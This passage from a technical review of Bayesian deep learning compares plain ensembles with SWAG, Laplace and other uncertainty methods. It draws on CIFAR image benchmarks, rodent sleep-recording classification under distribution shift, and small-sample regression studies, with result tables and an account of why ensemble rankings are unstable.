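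The table gives NLL and ECE on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images.

| Networks | Plain, NLL | Plain, ECE | SWAG, NLL | SWAG, ECE | Laplace, NLL | Laplace, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.066 | 0.960 | 0.020 | 0.997 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.019 | 0.863 | 0.037 | 0.884 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.034 | 0.802 | 0.063 | 0.813 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.049 | 0.772 | 0.079 | 0.779 | 0.082 |

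The Bayesian additions improve a single network, but by five networks the plain ensemble performs better. Accuracy is nearly identical throughout, so the difference comes from the predicted probabilities. The standard errors, about 0.001, are too small for chance to explain the gaps at 20 networks.

Much of this follows from how averaging works. For any image, the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members:

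$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p^{(i)}_k\;\leq\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_k p^{(i)}_k.$$

If every member of an ensemble is calibrated at 74% accuracy, their average confidence is 74%, and the ensemble's confidence is 74% or lower. If the ensemble gets 79% right, it is therefore underconfident by at least five points. When the members start out overconfident, the ensemble's confidence can drop without making it underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues tuned each network's Laplace or SWAG settings separately, which makes the members well calibrated. Shrinking the spread of the members' weight distributions improved the ensembles' NLL in almost every case, but drawing more samples didn't help.

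The benefit appears on unfamiliar data. Jordahn and colleagues, for example, tested CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and the ensembles with Bayesian members had higher AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images at every ensemble size. The advantage was very small with 10 or 20 members, and no single method was best across datasets. These AUROCs don't measure performance on altered images.

Seligmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off on corrupted CIFAR-10. On clean images, the SWAG ensemble had a worse NLL than the plain ensemble (0.258 against 0.174) because it was underconfident. At the strongest corruption, it had the better NLL (0.841 against 0.937). It was still underconfident there, with a signed ECE of +0.082, while the plain ensemble had become overconfident by about the same amount (−0.075).

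Jordahn and colleagues recommend plain ensembles to anyone who can store ten or more networks. SWAG with 100 saved deviations needs roughly as much memory per member as 100 networks, enough for a very large plain ensemble. Last-layer Laplace adds far less memory, so it suits users who can store only one or two networks.

### Sleep recordings from mice and rats

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (October 2026), Sørensen, Richter and colleagues trained networks to label every four seconds of a rodent's electrical recordings as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice and used 36 more, from other mice of the same kind, as the familiar test set.

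The shifted data come from five other groups: 28 recordings from mice with narcolepsy, two groups of mice from outside laboratories (4 and 6 recordings), a group that differs in both laboratory and genotype (4), and rats from another laboratory (8). The three labels are still valid for all five. Recording equipment and scoring habits may also differ, so it isn't possible to tell from the study which change hurt performance.

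Sørensen and colleagues used U-Sleep, which they adapted from human sleep scoring, and a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. They compared a standard version of each with nine other methods and with temperature scaling. Of these methods, SWA predicts with only the average weights from SWAG, and VGD is variational inference with one fixed variance for all weights. Each ensemble had ten members. The table reports macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights the three sleep stages equally. The NLL values are for the shifted groups.

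| Method | U-Sleep F1, familiar | U-Sleep F1, shifted | U-Sleep NLL | Recurrent F1, familiar | Recurrent F1, shifted | Recurrent NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | 0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.460 | 90.5 | 77.1 | 0.396 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | 0.423 |
| Mean-field inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | 0.415 | 90.8 | 77.4 | 0.390 |
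| VGD | 90.6 | 75.2 | 0.473 | 91.5 | 79.2 | 0.356 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 0.362 | 91.2 | 78.7 | 0.375 |
| SWA | 91.5 | 78.0 | 0.435 | 91.7 | 77.2 | 0.396 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 0.376 | 91.8 | 78.8 | 0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 0.299 | 91.3 | 79.7 | 0.347 |
| Ensemble of SWA networks | 91.9 | 82.2 | 0.315 | 91.9 | 77.7 | 0.382 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 91.9 | 82.5 | 0.311 | 91.9 | 78.9 | 0.352 |

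On familiar mice, the best methods improved F1 by about two points for U-Sleep and by less for the recurrent network. On the shifted groups, the deep ensemble improved U-Sleep by 6.1 points and the recurrent network by 2.6, and had the lowest NLL for both. Temperature scaling recovered only a small part of that improvement, so the ensemble does more than lower overall confidence.

Local uncertainty helped a little under shift. SWAG beat SWA on every average shifted score, and the SWAG ensemble had a lower NLL than the SWA ensemble on both architectures. For the recurrent network, local uncertainty made the score on familiar mice slightly worse (0.136 against 0.133), the pattern Jordahn and colleagues describe. When Sørensen and colleagues ranked the methods by NLL within each group, the SWAG ensemble had the best average rank, although the plain ensemble had a lower mean NLL on the shifted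 groups.

Entropy averaged over each recording separated shifted recordings from familiar ones with an AUROC of 72% for the standard U-Sleep and 83% for its SWAG ensemble. Two older sleep-scoring programs that do not average over networks reached 88% and 86%, although their NLL on the shifted groups was much worse. A program's entropy can therefore be good at detecting recordings from a new laboratory even when its predicted probabilities for them are poor.

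The versions of the recurrent network also ranked differently on detection and selective prediction. The SWA ensemble was best at detecting shifted recordings, with an AUROC of 85% against 81% for the deep ensemble. Sørensen and colleagues scored selective prediction by the average error rate on the windows kept, which was 0.055 for both the SWA ensemble and the standard network but 0.036 for the deep ensemble.

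Entropy also predicted where two human scorers disagreed, with AUROCs between 71% and 77%, but averaging models did not consistently improve this. Splitting entropy into its two parts did not consistently help either, and the part that measures disagreement between networks was generally less informative. Scorers probably disagree because a window is ambiguous, and adding another network trained on the same labels does not resolve the ambiguity.

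### Few training examples and single runs

Over five training runs, the standard U-Sleep's mean F1 on the shifted groups has a 95% confidence interval of ±4.4 points. A single run could have given a noticeably better or worse baseline, and a different best method among those with similar scores.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured this problem for small training sets. They compared six methods on five regression datasets, where the network predicts a number, such as the strength of a concrete mix. For each training size, they drew 50 random training sets and trained every method on each. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for numerical forecasts, and fitted a statistical model to the results. The table gives the estimated probability that Monte Carlo dropout is better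 on average than a deep ensemble.

| Training examples | Yacht | Concrete | Energy | Synthetic | Kin8nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13% | 91% | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| 50 | 1% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 83% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | – | 45% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | – | 95% | – | 100% | 100% |

On the synthetic data, the ensemble clearly beats dropout, but with 20 more examples dropout clearly beats the ensemble. On Energy, the advantage shifts from dropout to the ensemble between 100 and 200 examples. Which method looks better also depends on the dataset, since the Yacht results favor ensembles and the Kin8nm results favor dropout.

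A single run can rank two methods wrongly even when it is clear which is better on average. With 50 synthetic examples, dropout's average score was 0.192 and the ensemble's was 0.206 (lower is better), and the model gave a probability of nearly 1 that dropout was better on average. But the scores varied by 0.015 and 0.017 from one training set to the next, and Zhan and colleagues estimate that a new experiment would rank the two methods correctly only 72% of the time. Raising that figure to 80% took at least 200 examples on these data.

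Zhan and colleagues studied only regression, using networks with two hidden layers and test data from the same source as the training data. They leave open whether classifiers or larger networks behave the same way. Still, the remedy of repeating the comparison on several random training sets applies equally to image classifiers, such as the networks Raina and Schmah trained on 500 digits.
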